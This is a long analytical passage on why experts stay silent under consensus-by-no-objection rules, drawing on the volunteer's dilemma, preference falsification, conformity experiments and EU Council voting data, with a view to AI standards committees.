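Suppose an expert dislikes a clause. Let *b* be what the expert gains if it is changed, *c* what the expert loses by objecting, and *s* the chance that an objection succeeds. A self-interested expert objects if *s* × *b* is greater than *c*. If changing the clause is worth ten hours of the expert's time and objecting takes three, the expert needs a better than 30 per cent chance of success.

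Objecting takes work, including explaining the problem and drafting better wording, but much of what deters people may be social. Krick notes that people who suddenly object at the end of a long discussion, with no new argument, are likely to meet with contempt. In a group that meets for years, colleagues can retaliate by being less helpful on the objector's next proposal. Objecting therefore tends to get harder as a meeting approaches agreement, which is when the chair asks for objections.

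This model assumes that the expert cares only about the result, but some people object even when they know they will lose. In a passage quoted in *Quick Take*, a newsletter post, the economist Timur Kuran explains that people also value expressing what they think, because it displays their integrity. If that is worth *v* to the expert, the condition becomes *s* × *b* + *v* > *c*, and the expert will speak even when *s* is zero if *v* is greater than *c*.

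### The volunteer's dilemma

If an objection succeeds, everyone who disliked the clause benefits, but only the person who objected bears the burden. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game with this structure, in which one volunteer can secure a benefit for the whole group. Each player would prefer someone else to volunteer, but if they all wait, nobody benefits.

To apply the game to a meeting, suppose that *n* experts oppose a clause and one objection is certain to change it. Each opponent gains *b* if the clause changes, and anyone who objects loses a smaller amount, *c*. Each decides without knowing what the others will do. In the symmetric equilibrium, every opponent stays silent with the same probability, *q*, and none can do better by behaving differently.

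An opponent who speaks gets *b* − *c* for certain. One who stays silent gets *b* if at least one of the other *n* − 1 opponents speaks, which is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)) on average. The two must be equal, since otherwise everyone would choose the better one. So *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, and the chance that all *n* stay silent is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). If the cost is 30 per cent of the benefit, the results are:

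| Opponents | Chance that each one speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 9% |
| 3 | 45% | 16% |
| 5 | 26% | 22% |
| 10 | 13% | 26% |
| 20 | 6% | 28% |

A single opponent always objects, but when there are ten, all of them stay silent about a quarter of the time. If each of the ten were as willing to object as they would be in a group of two, the chance of silence would be about six in a million. Having more allies doesn't benefit the opponents, because each still expects to gain only *b* − *c*, which any of them could get by objecting.

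Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But experiments have not confirmed the prediction that larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer at all, so the last column of the table may exaggerate the problem in a big committee.

The assumption that everyone decides at once is also doubtful. If the chair asks each person in turn, the last opponent knows that nobody else has objected. Since *b* is greater than *c*, that person will speak, and the model no longer produces total silence. A general question to the room, followed by a short pause, is much closer to Diekmann's game. Real opponents also differ in how much they care, and may not know how many others agree with them.

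Myatt and Wallace, in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, describe other equilibria in which one player always volunteers and everyone else relies on that person, who need not be the one with the lowest cost. Many committees have a member whom the others rely on to object. If that member misses a meeting, objections may go unspoken.

### When the chair can overrule a lone objector

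Diekmann's game changes considerably if one objection is not enough, for example if the chair overrules a lone objector but gives way to two. Total silence is then an equilibrium, because anyone who expects the others to stay silent also expects to be overruled, and so has no reason to take the trouble to object.

With ten opponents and the same 30 per cent cost, there are also symmetric equilibria in which people sometimes speak. In the one where they speak most often, each opponent objects with a probability of about 20 per cent. The clause still survives about 37 per cent of the time, usually because only one person objects and the chair overrules them. If the cost rises above about 39 per cent of the benefit, total silence is the only symmetric equilibrium.

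Opponents could avoid this by talking before the meeting and agreeing to object together. That is easier for experts who already know one another, or whose employers coordinate their positions, than for a newcomer from a small charity. The IETF's RFC 7282 does not let a chair dismiss an objection just because only one person holds it, so opponents whose chair follows it should be closer to Diekmann's original game, in which one volunteer is enough.

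### Preference falsification

In the volunteer's dilemma, an expert who learns that others share their objection has less reason to speak. Kuran's work suggests that the expert would have more reason to speak. Econlib's *The prevalence of preference falsification* quotes the definitions in Kuran's book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. A private preference is what someone would express without social pressure, and a public preference is what they convey to others. Preference falsification means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

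*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses this idea to explain why certain major revolutions took people by surprise. People who dislike a government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. A minor event can make the opposition look slightly stronger, which encourages more people to show their dislike, and a government that seemed secure may suddenly lose its support.

The same could happen on a small scale in a meeting. Suppose five experts all dislike a clause. Two will object once one other person has, and the remaining three will object once two, three and four others have, respectively. Nobody speaks, and the chair declares agreement. If one of the first two is in a bad mood and objects without waiting, the other four follow in turn, and the chair faces five objections even though the experts' opinions of the clause are the same.

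Kuran's theory of preference falsification concerns governments that can punish their opponents, and an expert who annoys a convenor risks far less. But the benefit of objecting to one clause in a long technical document is also small, so a modest social penalty could be enough to keep someone quiet. The theory also applies only to people who conceal a view they hold, so it does not explain the silence of experts who have not read the clause or do not care about it.

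### Withholding evidence under a unanimity rule

People may also keep facts to themselves. An expert who supports a clause might not mention a test they know went badly. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) showed that a unanimity rule can make this problem worse, even though it requires everyone to be convinced.

In their example, three jurors must decide whether to convict a defendant who is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each juror privately sees one piece of evidence, which is more likely to be right than wrong. Cautious jurors would convict only if all three pieces pointed to guilt, while tough jurors would convict if at least one did. No juror knows which type the others are. Before the real vote, the jurors report their evidence in a straw poll.

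If conviction requires unanimity and the other two jurors report honestly, a tough juror whose evidence points to innocence has a reason to lie about it. This juror's report changes the verdict only when both of the others have reported guilt and at least one of them is cautious. In that case the tough juror already wants to convict, and can secure a conviction by falsely reporting guilt. If the other reports point to innocence instead, the juror can still veto a conviction by voting to acquit, so lying is safe.

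Under majority rule, the lie can backfire. If the other two are also tough and have evidence of innocence, a false report of guilt persuades them to convict someone whom all three would have acquitted on the true evidence. The liar has only one vote and cannot stop them. Let *a* be the chance that a piece of evidence is right and *h* the chance that a juror is cautious. The tough juror does best by being honest if

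((1 − *h*)/*h*)² ≥ *a*(1 − *a*) / (*a*³ + (1 − *a*)³).

If 60 per cent of potential jurors are cautious, this holds once the evidence is correct about 74 per cent of the time. Austen-Smith and Feddersen also prove more generally that, under unanimity, all members can be expected to share their evidence honestly only if they could never disagree about the right decision once they knew all of the evidence.

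In a standards group, adopting a clause corresponds to conviction and leaving it out to acquittal. The comparison is imperfect because experts, unlike jurors, often lack a secure veto. An expert who withholds a bad test result may be unable to block the clause later, so withholding it is riskier than in the jury model.

Majority rule may not do much better in such a group. It encourages honesty in the example because jurors are unsure of one another's leanings. If members have different leanings and everyone knows them, no voting rule makes all of them fully honest, according to an earlier result by Peter Coughlan that Austen-Smith and Feddersen discuss. Experts in a working group usually know who employs whom. Later theory also reverses the main result when people can prove what they report, and finds that unanimity then encourages honesty best. A company can share a test report for others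 to check, but it would struggle to prove that it had run no other tests.

### The case for non-opposition

Requiring everyone's active agreement would take a lot of time and effort. *The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) distinguishes the external costs of a collective decision, which a person bears because of what others do, from its decision-making costs, which are the person's own time and effort in taking part.

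In their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock relate external costs and decision-making costs to the number of people who must agree. If any one resident could order road repairs at the town's expense, residents would order too many and everyone would pay for them. These external costs fall as more people have to agree, reaching zero under unanimity. Decision-making costs rise, and they rise sharply near unanimity because each person can hold out for concessions. The best rule minimises their total.

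Suppose a member of a working group expects to spend 10 hours in meetings and lose the equivalent of 40 hours to bad clauses if half the group can decide. If three quarters must agree, the member might spend 25 hours in meetings and lose 15 to bad clauses. If everyone must agree, the member might lose nothing to bad clauses but spend 120 hours in meetings. The totals are 50, 40 and 120, so the member should prefer the three-quarters rule. Buchanan and Tullock would move closer to unanimity for decisions that could seriously harm someone. A clause that might force a company to withdraw a product therefore deserves more effort to reach agreement than the numbering of the annexes.

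Krick thinks non-opposition can strike a reasonable balance. It is quicker than unanimity, and although it is usually slower than a majority vote, it gives the losing side more chance to shape the text. That benefit depends on the losing side speaking up. Buchanan and Tullock's calculation also covers only members of the group, but a weak AI standard could harm job applicants or borrowers who have never heard of the committee.

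Deciding by non-opposition also saves a group from voting on matters that nobody disputes. A committee with 300 comments to settle would need ten hours for voting if each vote took two minutes. Urfalino adds that the rule suits groups that want to decide without dividing, since it produces no official winners and losers. This may protect the losing side, including the government ministers whom Novak describes concealing their defeats in the Council.

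Supporters can also argue that a vote gives mild and strong preferences equal weight, whereas people tend to object only when they care. Krick accepts that how strongly people feel affects their influence under non-opposition, but sees this as a source of inequality and cites the worry that it favours oversensitive or forward people.

In the simple model, people who stay silent may also care more than those who object, because the decision depends on how much someone cares relative to the burden of objecting. A junior engineer will keep quiet if a change is worth ten hours to them but they fear that objecting would be a burden equal to twelve. A senior colleague may object if the change is worth three hours to them, the burden is equal to one, and the chance of success is high enough. The chair then hears only from the person who cares less. Silence is a fair measure of weak feelings only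 when the burden of objecting is about the same for everyone.

### Predictions

If most silent people are content or indifferent, a private survey taken before the chair declares agreement should show little opposition, and few people should complain afterwards. If people stay silent because they find speaking up too difficult or risky, the survey should show more opposition than people voiced in the meeting, especially among junior people and newcomers. Letting people object anonymously or in writing should then bring out more objections.

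Diekmann's game and Kuran's theory differ most clearly in what they predict when opponents learn that many others share their view. If people are free-riding on one another, each should become less likely to speak, and usually no one should object after the first person does. If they are afraid of standing alone, the news should embolden them, and one objection should lead to others. Mailing lists and recordings of meetings could show whether first objections are usually followed by more, although a second person may also object because the first pointed out a problem they had missed.

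If chairs readily overrule lone objectors, most objections raised in meetings should come from people who have already found allies. Where experts expect an objection to fare better in a later vote than with the chair, objections that nobody raised in the working group should appear in the comments and votes of national standards bodies.

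## Laboratory experiments on decision rules and minority voices

In a laboratory, researchers can find out what each person thinks before a group decides, then change one feature of the procedure at a time. Psychologists have used such experiments to study people who disagree with everyone else in their group, and economists and political scientists have used them to compare voting rules. But no published experiment appears to have tested the procedure that AI committees use, in which silence counts as agreement.

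### One person against the group

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, asked groups of seven to nine male students to say aloud, in turn, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one student in each group were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People who judge such lines alone make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, but the 123 real participants gave the group's wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time on those rounds.

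About a quarter of the participants never went along with the group, while others went along nearly every time. In interviews afterwards, some of those who had conformed said they had quickly concluded that they must be wrong, and others said they had not wanted to spoil the results. All those who had conformed underestimated how often they had done so. A committee that asks its members whether they felt free to object may therefore get an overly reassuring answer.

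A few people were enough to create this pressure. Participants made errors 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three. Fifteen opponents had no more effect than three.

A single dissenter removed most of the pressure to conform, even when the dissenter was also wrong. Participants made only a quarter as many errors when one other person gave correct answers as they did against a unanimous group. When one person instead disagreed with the majority by choosing a line even further from the correct length, participants' errors fell to 9 per cent.

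Participants conformed more after losing an ally. In one version, a partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, after which participants conformed about as often as people who had never had a partner. Errors rose less if the partner left the room, supposedly to meet the dean. So if a chair persuades one of two objectors to give way, the other may fall silent too, and the chair could easily believe that the argument had convinced them both.

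The ally effect fits Kuran's idea that people fear standing alone. It does not rule out free-riding of the kind in Diekmann's game, because Asch's participants had to answer every round and so could not leave disagreeing to their partner.

Most answers in Asch's main experiment were still correct. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists present such studies, argues that accounts of the experiment often neglect this independence. It also argues that the artificial task may have made some participants doubt themselves rather than fear disapproval. An expert who defers because everyone else seems certain may have sincerely changed their mind rather than hidden an objection.

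The basic result has held up. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern, each placed with five confederates, and found an error rate of 33 per cent. Paying participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer reduced it to 25 per cent.

Franzen and Mader also asked five yes-or-no political questions, which are closer to committee work because measurement cannot settle them. When the confederates said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of participants agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the confederates said the opposite. The average difference over the five questions was 38 percentage points. However, the participants may rarely have thought about these questions, whereas an expert may have spent years on the subject of a clause.

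### Writing down an answer first

Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) varied Asch's procedure with 101 students at New York University. Each participant heard or saw wrong answers from three others in 24 rounds. Participants who sat with the others and answered aloud averaged 7.1 errors in the direction of the group. Those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button averaged 5.9. The difference probably understates the effect of privacy, since some of those behind partitions did not realise their answers were anonymous.

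Writing down a judgment beforehand made a much larger difference. Some participants noted theirs on an unsigned sheet, which they later threw away. They averaged only 1.7 errors, even when they then answered aloud in front of the others. A chair could try asking experts to write down their view of a clause before the discussion starts.

Deutsch and Gerard also promised theatre tickets to the groups that made the fewest errors. Participants in this condition answered anonymously and made an average of 12.5 errors, more than twice as many as those not offered the prize. Conforming to wrong answers made their group less likely to win, but nearly half of them mentioned an obligation to the other members. Members of a working group that sees itself as a team trying to meet a deadline might feel a similar obligation.

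### Voting rules with and without discussion

In jury experiments, each juror receives a private piece of evidence, and the group tries to reach the right verdict. If conviction requires a unanimous vote, one juror's vote matters only when all the others vote to convict. A juror who realizes this may conclude that the others have seen evidence of guilt, and vote to convict despite holding evidence of innocence.

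Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether people vote against their own evidence, using groups of three and six, majority and unanimity rules, and votes with and without prior deliberation. A large fraction of participants did so under unanimity. Even when a recorded vote is unanimous, then, some voters may have had evidence against the decision.

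In theory, this behaviour should lead juries to convict more innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found the opposite. They could explain it by allowing for some error in how people vote, since a single mistaken vote to acquit prevents a unanimous conviction.

*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, both in groups whose members wanted the same outcome and in groups whose members had conflicting interests. The three rules produced significantly different outcomes when members could not talk, but discussion shrank the differences considerably and improved decisions under every rule. This suggests that a standards group's choice between voting and seeking consensus may matter less if its members discuss the text properly first.

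*The Value of Consensus* (Puca, Saral and Sepe, 2023) reports an experiment in which groups of five guessed which of two boxes of red and blue balls a computer had chosen. Each member drew a ball and could tell the others about it, but in some groups had to pay to do so. The experiment compared majority rule with two kinds of unanimity. Under "veto" unanimity, any one member could impose a default answer. Under "consensus" unanimity, all five had to vote for the same box, or the group made no decision.

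Majority rule and consensus unanimity did about equally well when talking was free. When members had to pay to talk, groups under consensus unanimity talked more than the others and were the most likely to avoid a wrong answer, but their members did not necessarily earn more after paying for the discussion.

Part of this advantage may come from the rules for discussion. Under consensus unanimity, any one member could start a discussion, and it continued until all five agreed to stop. Under majority rule, it took three members to start a discussion and three to end it. In a standards meeting the chair can usually close the discussion, so a lone expert with doubts may not have the power that consensus unanimity gave each group member.

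### The delay that unanimity adds

In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2013) studied groups dividing a sum of money. In this kind of game, one member proposes a division and the others accept or reject it. If the proposal fails, the group tries again, and the delay costs the members money.

Unanimity can cause delay because more people have to accept, and because each of them may demand more. Suppose one of three people makes an offer, and each of the other two has an 80 per cent chance of accepting it. The offer passes 96 per cent of the time under majority rule, which requires only one of them to accept, and 64 per cent of the time under unanimity. If having a veto leads them to demand more, so that each accepts only 70 per cent of the time, the offer passes under unanimity only 49 per cent of the time.

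Miller and Vanberg found that individuals rejected offers more often under unanimity, which added to the delay. In a follow-up, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), they found that proposals also failed more often in larger groups under both rules. Unanimity caused delay in both small and large groups, but it did not add more delay in the large ones.

*Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* cites theoretical work showing that a majority may settle too early when waiting would leave more to share. The paper mentions standard-setting committees as one application of bargaining models. A standards group might likewise adopt a weak test for AI systems when a better one is a few months away.

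Deciding by absence of objection probably delays a group less than these experiments suggest. Players who dislike an offer can vote against it, but an expert who dislikes a clause has to interrupt the meeting and explain why. If many experts stay silent instead, the group will finish quickly, so a fast decision is poor evidence that its members agree.

### How much outnumbered people speak

For *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker put 470 people into 94 groups of five, with zero to five women in each. Each group had to choose a just way to redistribute the money its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. The researchers rolled dice to assign each group majority rule or unanimity. The groups talked for an average of 25 minutes and voted by secret ballot.

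An equal share of the conversation would be 20 per cent each. The average shares in the mixed groups were:

| Women in the group | Majority: each woman | Majority: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

In a 25-minute discussion, a lone woman would speak for about three and a quarter minutes under majority rule and four and a half under unanimity. Karpowitz and colleagues think this is because unanimity makes every vote necessary, so the group expects to hear from everyone. But unanimity also helped lone men. In groups of one man and four women, the man took nearly 29 per cent of the conversation under unanimity, much more than the average woman, whereas their shares were nearly equal under majority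 rule.

Group members were also more likely to name people who spoke more as the most influential. *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* (Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, 2014) also examined interruptions. When women were few and the group decided by majority rule, they received more negative interruptions than positive ones, and both they and others saw them as less influential. Under unanimity, they received more positive interruptions than negative ones.

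The figures for lone women come from only 19 groups, and all the participants were white. Speaking time also includes agreement and small talk, so the experiment does not show that unanimity produced more objections.

### The missing experiment on silence

Asch's participants often gave in when they were outnumbered, whereas unanimity gave lone women in the redistribution experiment more of a voice. The two situations differ in several ways that matter for a chair's call for objections:

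| Procedure | Must each person answer? | Do others learn who gave which answer? | Does a dissenter have an ally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asch's main experiment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asch's experiment with a partner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Redistribution under unanimity | Yes | No, the ballot is secret | Sometimes |
| Call for objections | No | Yes, if someone objects | Often unknown until someone speaks |

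With a secret ballot under a unanimity rule, a person can block a proposal without openly opposing the group. In a call for objections, an opponent has to object publicly, perhaps without knowing of any ally, and can avoid the discomfort by staying silent. Asch's participants could not stay silent, because they had to give an answer even if they disliked every option. They also had no veto, and their answers did not bind anyone.

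A study at Ohio State University came closer to testing silence. According to Neuroscience News' *People in the Minority Often Self-Silence, Affecting Their Behavior*, 248 students each spent three minutes discussing a proposal for more plant-based food on campus with someone secretly working for the researchers. Students with the minority view were more likely to avoid expressing it, especially when their partner held the majority view. Some expressed uncertainty or indifference, or changed the subject. None of these responses would count as an objection in a meeting, but the students had no decision to make.

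*The Sounds of Silence* reports three experiments on what people infer about quiet members of a conversation. Its lead author, Kimberlee Weaver Livnat, warned in Medical Xpress (2018) that leaders may take silence as agreement with their own view. A convenor who likes a clause could therefore take silence as support for it, while one who dislikes the clause would find the same silence worrying.

Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could ask participants privately what they think of a proposal, then randomly assign groups to a call for objections, a show of hands or a secret ballot, and count how many of the known opponents each procedure reveals. They could also vary the chair's question, comparing "Is everyone OK with this?" with Resnick's "Can anyone not live with it?" Until someone runs such an experiment, nobody can say whether a call for objections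 typically misses a tenth of the opponents or most of them.

### From students to AI experts

The ally effect and the benefit of writing down a view first probably apply to AI committees in some form, since neither depends on anything specific to students. The percentages are much less likely to be the same.

Many AI experts attend meetings on behalf of an employer with a settled position. Having that position in writing may strengthen an expert's resolve, much as writing down their answers did for Deutsch and Gerard's students. An academic or a volunteer from a small charity may have to rely on their own judgment. But an employer can also tell an expert to save objections for the clauses that affect its products, and an expert who stays silent for that reason has not given in to the group.

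Committee members deal with one another for years, while laboratory groups usually consist of strangers. Franzen and Mader leave open whether pressure to conform is stronger among people who know each other, or whether friends tolerate dissent better. Interviews with Council negotiators provide evidence about people in a similar position, but they lack a control group.

A clause with legal effect gives experts more reason to resist pressure than the one franc per answer that Franzen and Mader offered. However, they paid people for being correct, whereas a company may profit from a clause that its own expert knows is weak. Higher stakes could make that expert more determined to keep quiet.

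The benefits of unanimity are the hardest to reproduce outside the laboratory, because they depend on a veto that everyone takes seriously. An outnumbered expert in ISO had no veto under the 2024 Directives. That expert therefore had less power than any member of a laboratory group deciding by unanimity, and the other experts had less need to hear the minority view.

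## What Council voting records hide

Unlike the students in those experiments, ministers and diplomats in the Council of the European Union represent their governments and make binding law. The Council publishes the votes on the laws it adopts, so researchers can compare governments' recorded opposition with other evidence of what they wanted.

### How the Council decides without a vote

The Council can pass most laws by a qualified majority, which requires at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 of the current 27) with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Even if enough states support a proposal, four or more others can block it if together they have more than 35 per cent of the population. *The State of Consensus in the EU* (von Ondarza and Stürzer, 2024) gives Germany's share as 18.7 per cent and France's as 15.1. With Ireland (1.15) and Estonia (0.3), they would reach 35.25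 per cent and could stop a law that the other 23 governments wanted.

Only votes in favour count towards these thresholds, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, as Van Aken (2012) explains in *Voting in the Council of the European Union*. If 14 governments vote for a proposal, two vote against and 11 abstain, it fails by one vote. In a CEN or CENELEC ballot, where abstentions do not count, the same 14 would make up 87.5 per cent of the votes cast. When the Council needs unanimity, however, abstentions do not block a proposal.

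Ministers seldom go through such a count. The country that holds the Council's presidency, which rotates every six months, makes a proposal and declares it adopted if nobody objects. The political scientist Stéphanie Novak described this consensus by absence of objection in *The Opacity of Consensus* (2011), after 45 interviews with Council negotiators between 2006 and 2008. She reports that everyone at the table privately works out whether there are enough opponents to block the proposal in a vote, but nobody talks about voting.

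Officials do most of the work before ministers meet. Working parties of national experts examine a proposal and pass it to Coreper, a committee of the countries' ambassadors. Chairs may take informal polls, so the presidency nearly always knows the result in advance and rarely calls a vote it expects to lose. A government that wants a formal vote needs a majority of the Council to support the request, so a lone opponent cannot force the others to state their positions.

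The lack of a vote suits nearly everyone. Delegates prefer to stay ambiguous because supporting the text in a trial vote would end their chances of further concessions, while opposing it might lead the presidency to seek support elsewhere. The presidency can declare a majority that might look fragile if counted. Opponents avoid the embarrassment of losing in front of their colleagues.

A government that has lost then faces a second choice when the Council formally adopts the law. It can join the majority, or it can vote against the law or abstain, in which case the Council will publish that vote or abstention.

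### Counting contested laws

Hayes-Renshaw, Van Aken and Wallace (2006) collected data on contested votes between 1994 and 2004. Ministers rarely opposed a decision openly, and in nearly half of the contested votes only one country did. Nearly half of these votes concerned technical decisions on agriculture and fisheries. Germany voted no or abstained more often than any other country. Any majority voting on other decisions was implicit and took place mostly among officials, who left no systematic public record.

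Van Aken later extended the data to cover 1995 to 2010 and found 1,406 contested laws, about 20 per cent of the total on average. That share stayed fairly stable through three enlargements. Häge (2012), in *Coalition Building and Consensus in the Council of the European Union*, similarly put the average share of uncontested laws at 82 per cent for 1994 to 2006.

One of Van Aken's findings suggests that how governments are asked for their votes affects whether they register opposition. In urgent cases the Council can decide in writing, with its secretariat collecting each government's vote by a deadline, usually by email. About 6.6 per cent of the recorded votes took this form, and more governments opposed the outcome in these than in other votes. Silence in meetings may conceal opposition, but the difference may also arise because urgent matters are more divisive.

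László's master's thesis, *The 'Culture of Consensus' under Strain* (2025), covers 784 laws that the Council adopted by qualified majority between 2015 and 2023. At least one government voted against or abstained on 274 of them (35 per cent), and in 54 per cent of those cases only one government did so. László counts 21,952 individual votes, exactly 28 for each law. The EU has had only 27 members since the UK left in early 2020, so the total probably includes some blank entries.

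László expected the EU's crises over migration, Covid-19 and Ukraine to increase conflict. The share of contested votes varied between 5.6 and 71.4 per cent from one presidency to another but showed no upward trend. However, joint opposition by several governments became more common after 2017.

More recent data point to a decline in unanimity. The consultancy EUmatrix analysed over 1,700 Council decisions from July 2009 to March 2025. Its *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels* reports that the share of unanimous decisions fell from over 70 per cent in 2020–2022 to below 60 per cent. An update with data to 2025, *EU Council* (2026), describes unanimity as structurally lower and identifies Hungary as the main outlier.

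How often the Council appears to reach consensus depends on how a researcher treats abstentions. Von Ondarza and Stürzer examined more than 1,300 public votes held between December 2009, when the Treaty of Lisbon entered into force, and September 2023. No government voted against in almost 83 per cent of them, but every government voted in favour in only 64 per cent.

| Data | Period | What counts as contested | Contested share |
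|---|---|---|---|
| Häge | 1994–2006 | Any vote against or abstention | 18% |
| Van Aken | 1995–2010 | Any vote against or abstention | About 20% |
| von Ondarza and Stürzer | 2009–2023 | Any vote against | 17% |
| von Ondarza and Stürzer | 2009–2023 | Any vote against or abstention | 36% |
| László | 2015–2023 | Any vote against or abstention | 35% |
| EUmatrix | 2020–2022 | Any lack of unanimity | Under 30% |
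| EUmatrix | Early 2025 | Any lack of unanimity | Over 40% |

Counting abstentions more than doubles the share of laws counted as contested in von Ondarza and Stürzer's data. An abstention hinders a law's passage as much as a vote against it does, so the higher figure is the better measure of open disagreement. The rows are not fully comparable because researchers also differ in which laws they include.

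Von Ondarza and Stürzer's figures come from the EU Council Monitor, a database that held 1,635 votes by July 2025. The consensus rate in Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues' *Documentation European Union Council Monitor* does not count abstentions as opposition. If governments began to abstain more often without voting against, that rate would not fall.

Disagreement looks much rarer when measured by the share of dissenting votes than by the share of contested laws. László cites research that found governments sided with the majority in over 96 per cent of their votes. If 35 of every 100 laws were each opposed by one of the 27 governments, only 1.3 per cent of all votes would be dissenting.

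All these figures describe votes on the final compromise. According to Bochtler and colleagues, the Council does not publish most other votes, including those on its negotiating position for a law. The register also leaves out proposals that failed, but these are probably few, since Häge cites estimates that 90 to 95 per cent of the Commission's proposals eventually pass. There is more uncertainty about what governments thought of the laws that passed.

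### Losing without saying so

Delegates who dislike a proposal usually try to assemble a blocking minority, because the presidency then has to offer concessions. The presidency and the Commission try to break up that minority. *Decisions made by consensus in the Council of the European Union* (Novak, 2014) reports that unhappy delegations often stop voicing their objections once they see that they cannot stop the law. The presidency still tends to accommodate a large country that strongly objects, or a government that claims a vital national interest. Otherwise it generally stops negotiating once it has its majority.

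At that point a vote against cannot change the law, but journalists, lobbyists and opposition parties at home can use it to show that the minister lost. Negotiators told Novak that people at home usually saw such a vote as poor negotiation rather than principled opposition. A minister who had opposed a law in Brussels could also have trouble getting it through the national parliament. Some governments instructed their delegations not to publicise defeats.

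Open opposition can also hurt a government in Brussels, where the presidency and the Commission may resent it and be less helpful in later negotiations. Ambassadors who work together every day do not like to isolate themselves, and usually believe that being seen with the majority helps them in the long run. This is close to Urfalino's account of consent, which can include opposition that people choose not to voice.

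Some ministers vote against a law to send a signal to lobbies or voters. Novak found this mainly among ministers from a few countries, including Denmark, Germany and the UK. In some countries, ministers must make a vote against or an abstention public if the law does not meet their parliament's demands. Ministers from most other countries have no such duty and can join the majority.

The Council began publishing voting results in 1993, a year after Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty. Publication was supposed to make ministers more accountable, but Novak (2013) argues that it gave losers another reason to conceal their defeats. A member of the Council's secretariat said that showing votes on the internet deterred ministers from voting no. After the Council opened some sessions to the public, negotiators moved some of their bargaining to the lunch break. Voters cannot hold a minister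 responsible for a defeat they know nothing about. Novak sees a conflict here between avoiding blame and democratic accountability.

Publicity did not always protect ministers on the losing side. Ministers found it hard to oppose environmental measures in public, so presidencies sometimes moved those debates into open sessions to win their agreement. A minister who gave way under that pressure might then have been slow to apply the law at home.

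The interviews are good evidence that governments conceal defeats, and of why they do it, but we cannot tell from them what share of uncontested laws this explains. They are also nearly twenty years old. EUmatrix thinks politicians can now benefit at home from opposing decisions made in Brussels. If so, governments showing disagreement they would once have hidden may explain part of the recent fall in unanimity, and actual disagreement may have changed less than the votes suggest.

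Some governments also express disagreement by voting in favour and attaching a critical statement to the minutes. Novak cites research by Sara Hagemann and Julia De Clerck-Sachsse that found governments doing this instead of publicly voting against. László left these statements out because many are not clearly critical and their number varies by policy area. Leaving them all out avoids exaggerating conflict but misses some of it.

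### Comparing positions with votes

Another approach is to find out what governments wanted before they voted. In the Decision-Making in the European Union (DEU) project, researchers interview people close to a negotiation, identify the issues in dispute and place each government's position on a scale from 0 to 100.

A government can sincerely vote yes on a law that is far from its own position if the existing rules are even further away. Suppose that, on a scale of how strictly pollution is regulated, the existing rules are at 0 and the new law is at 30. A government that wanted 90 is 60 points from the new law but 90 from the old rules, so it has good reason to vote yes. A government that wanted 10 is 20 points from the new law but only 10 from the old rules. If it votes yes, it may well be concealing a defeat, unless it cares little about this issue or gained something elsewhere.

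Høyland and Hansen (2014), in *Issue-specific policy-positions and voting in the Council*, combined governments' positions on specific issues with voting records and weighted each issue by its importance to each government. They found that positions guided votes, and that the relationship became stronger when they estimated the positions missing from the data.

This is evidence against the strongest version of Novak's account, in which public votes would be unrelated to what governments wanted. But a lot of dissent could still be hidden. For example, 20 governments might prefer to keep the old rules, but only five of them vote against the new law, while every satisfied government votes for it. Positions would then help predict votes, even though the record would show no dissent from the other 15.

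Mihaleva's bachelor's thesis, *An analysis of the effects of Council voting rules* (2024), used DEU data on 363 issues in 141 proposals and found larger changes of position under qualified majority voting than under unanimity. This fits the idea that governments change position when others can outvote them, but it does not show whether they were persuaded, won concessions or gave up.

### Treating consensus as agreement

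Researchers who study only recorded votes leave out most of the decisions on which governments may really have agreed. Häge and Hug (2016), in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, examined this problem in the United Nations General Assembly, where countries adopt many resolutions without a vote. Studies restricted to recorded votes would have missed between 50 and 90 per cent of resolutions in most years from 1945 to 2011.

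Suppose two countries vote the same way in six out of ten recorded votes, and the Assembly adopts another 90 resolutions by consensus. Their rate of agreement is 60 per cent if a researcher ignores the 90, and 96 per cent if the researcher counts both countries as supporting them. In a year with 50 recorded votes and 50 consensus resolutions, the same 60 per cent agreement in recorded votes would give an overall rate of 80 per cent. The countries could therefore appear to agree less only because the Assembly voted more often.

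Häge and Hug count every consensus decision as a yes from every country. They accept that a country may have yielded to pressure or wanted to hide a defeat, but point out that the same can be true of a recorded yes. They think it more plausible that every country supported a resolution than that 20 to 40 per cent privately opposed it and said nothing.

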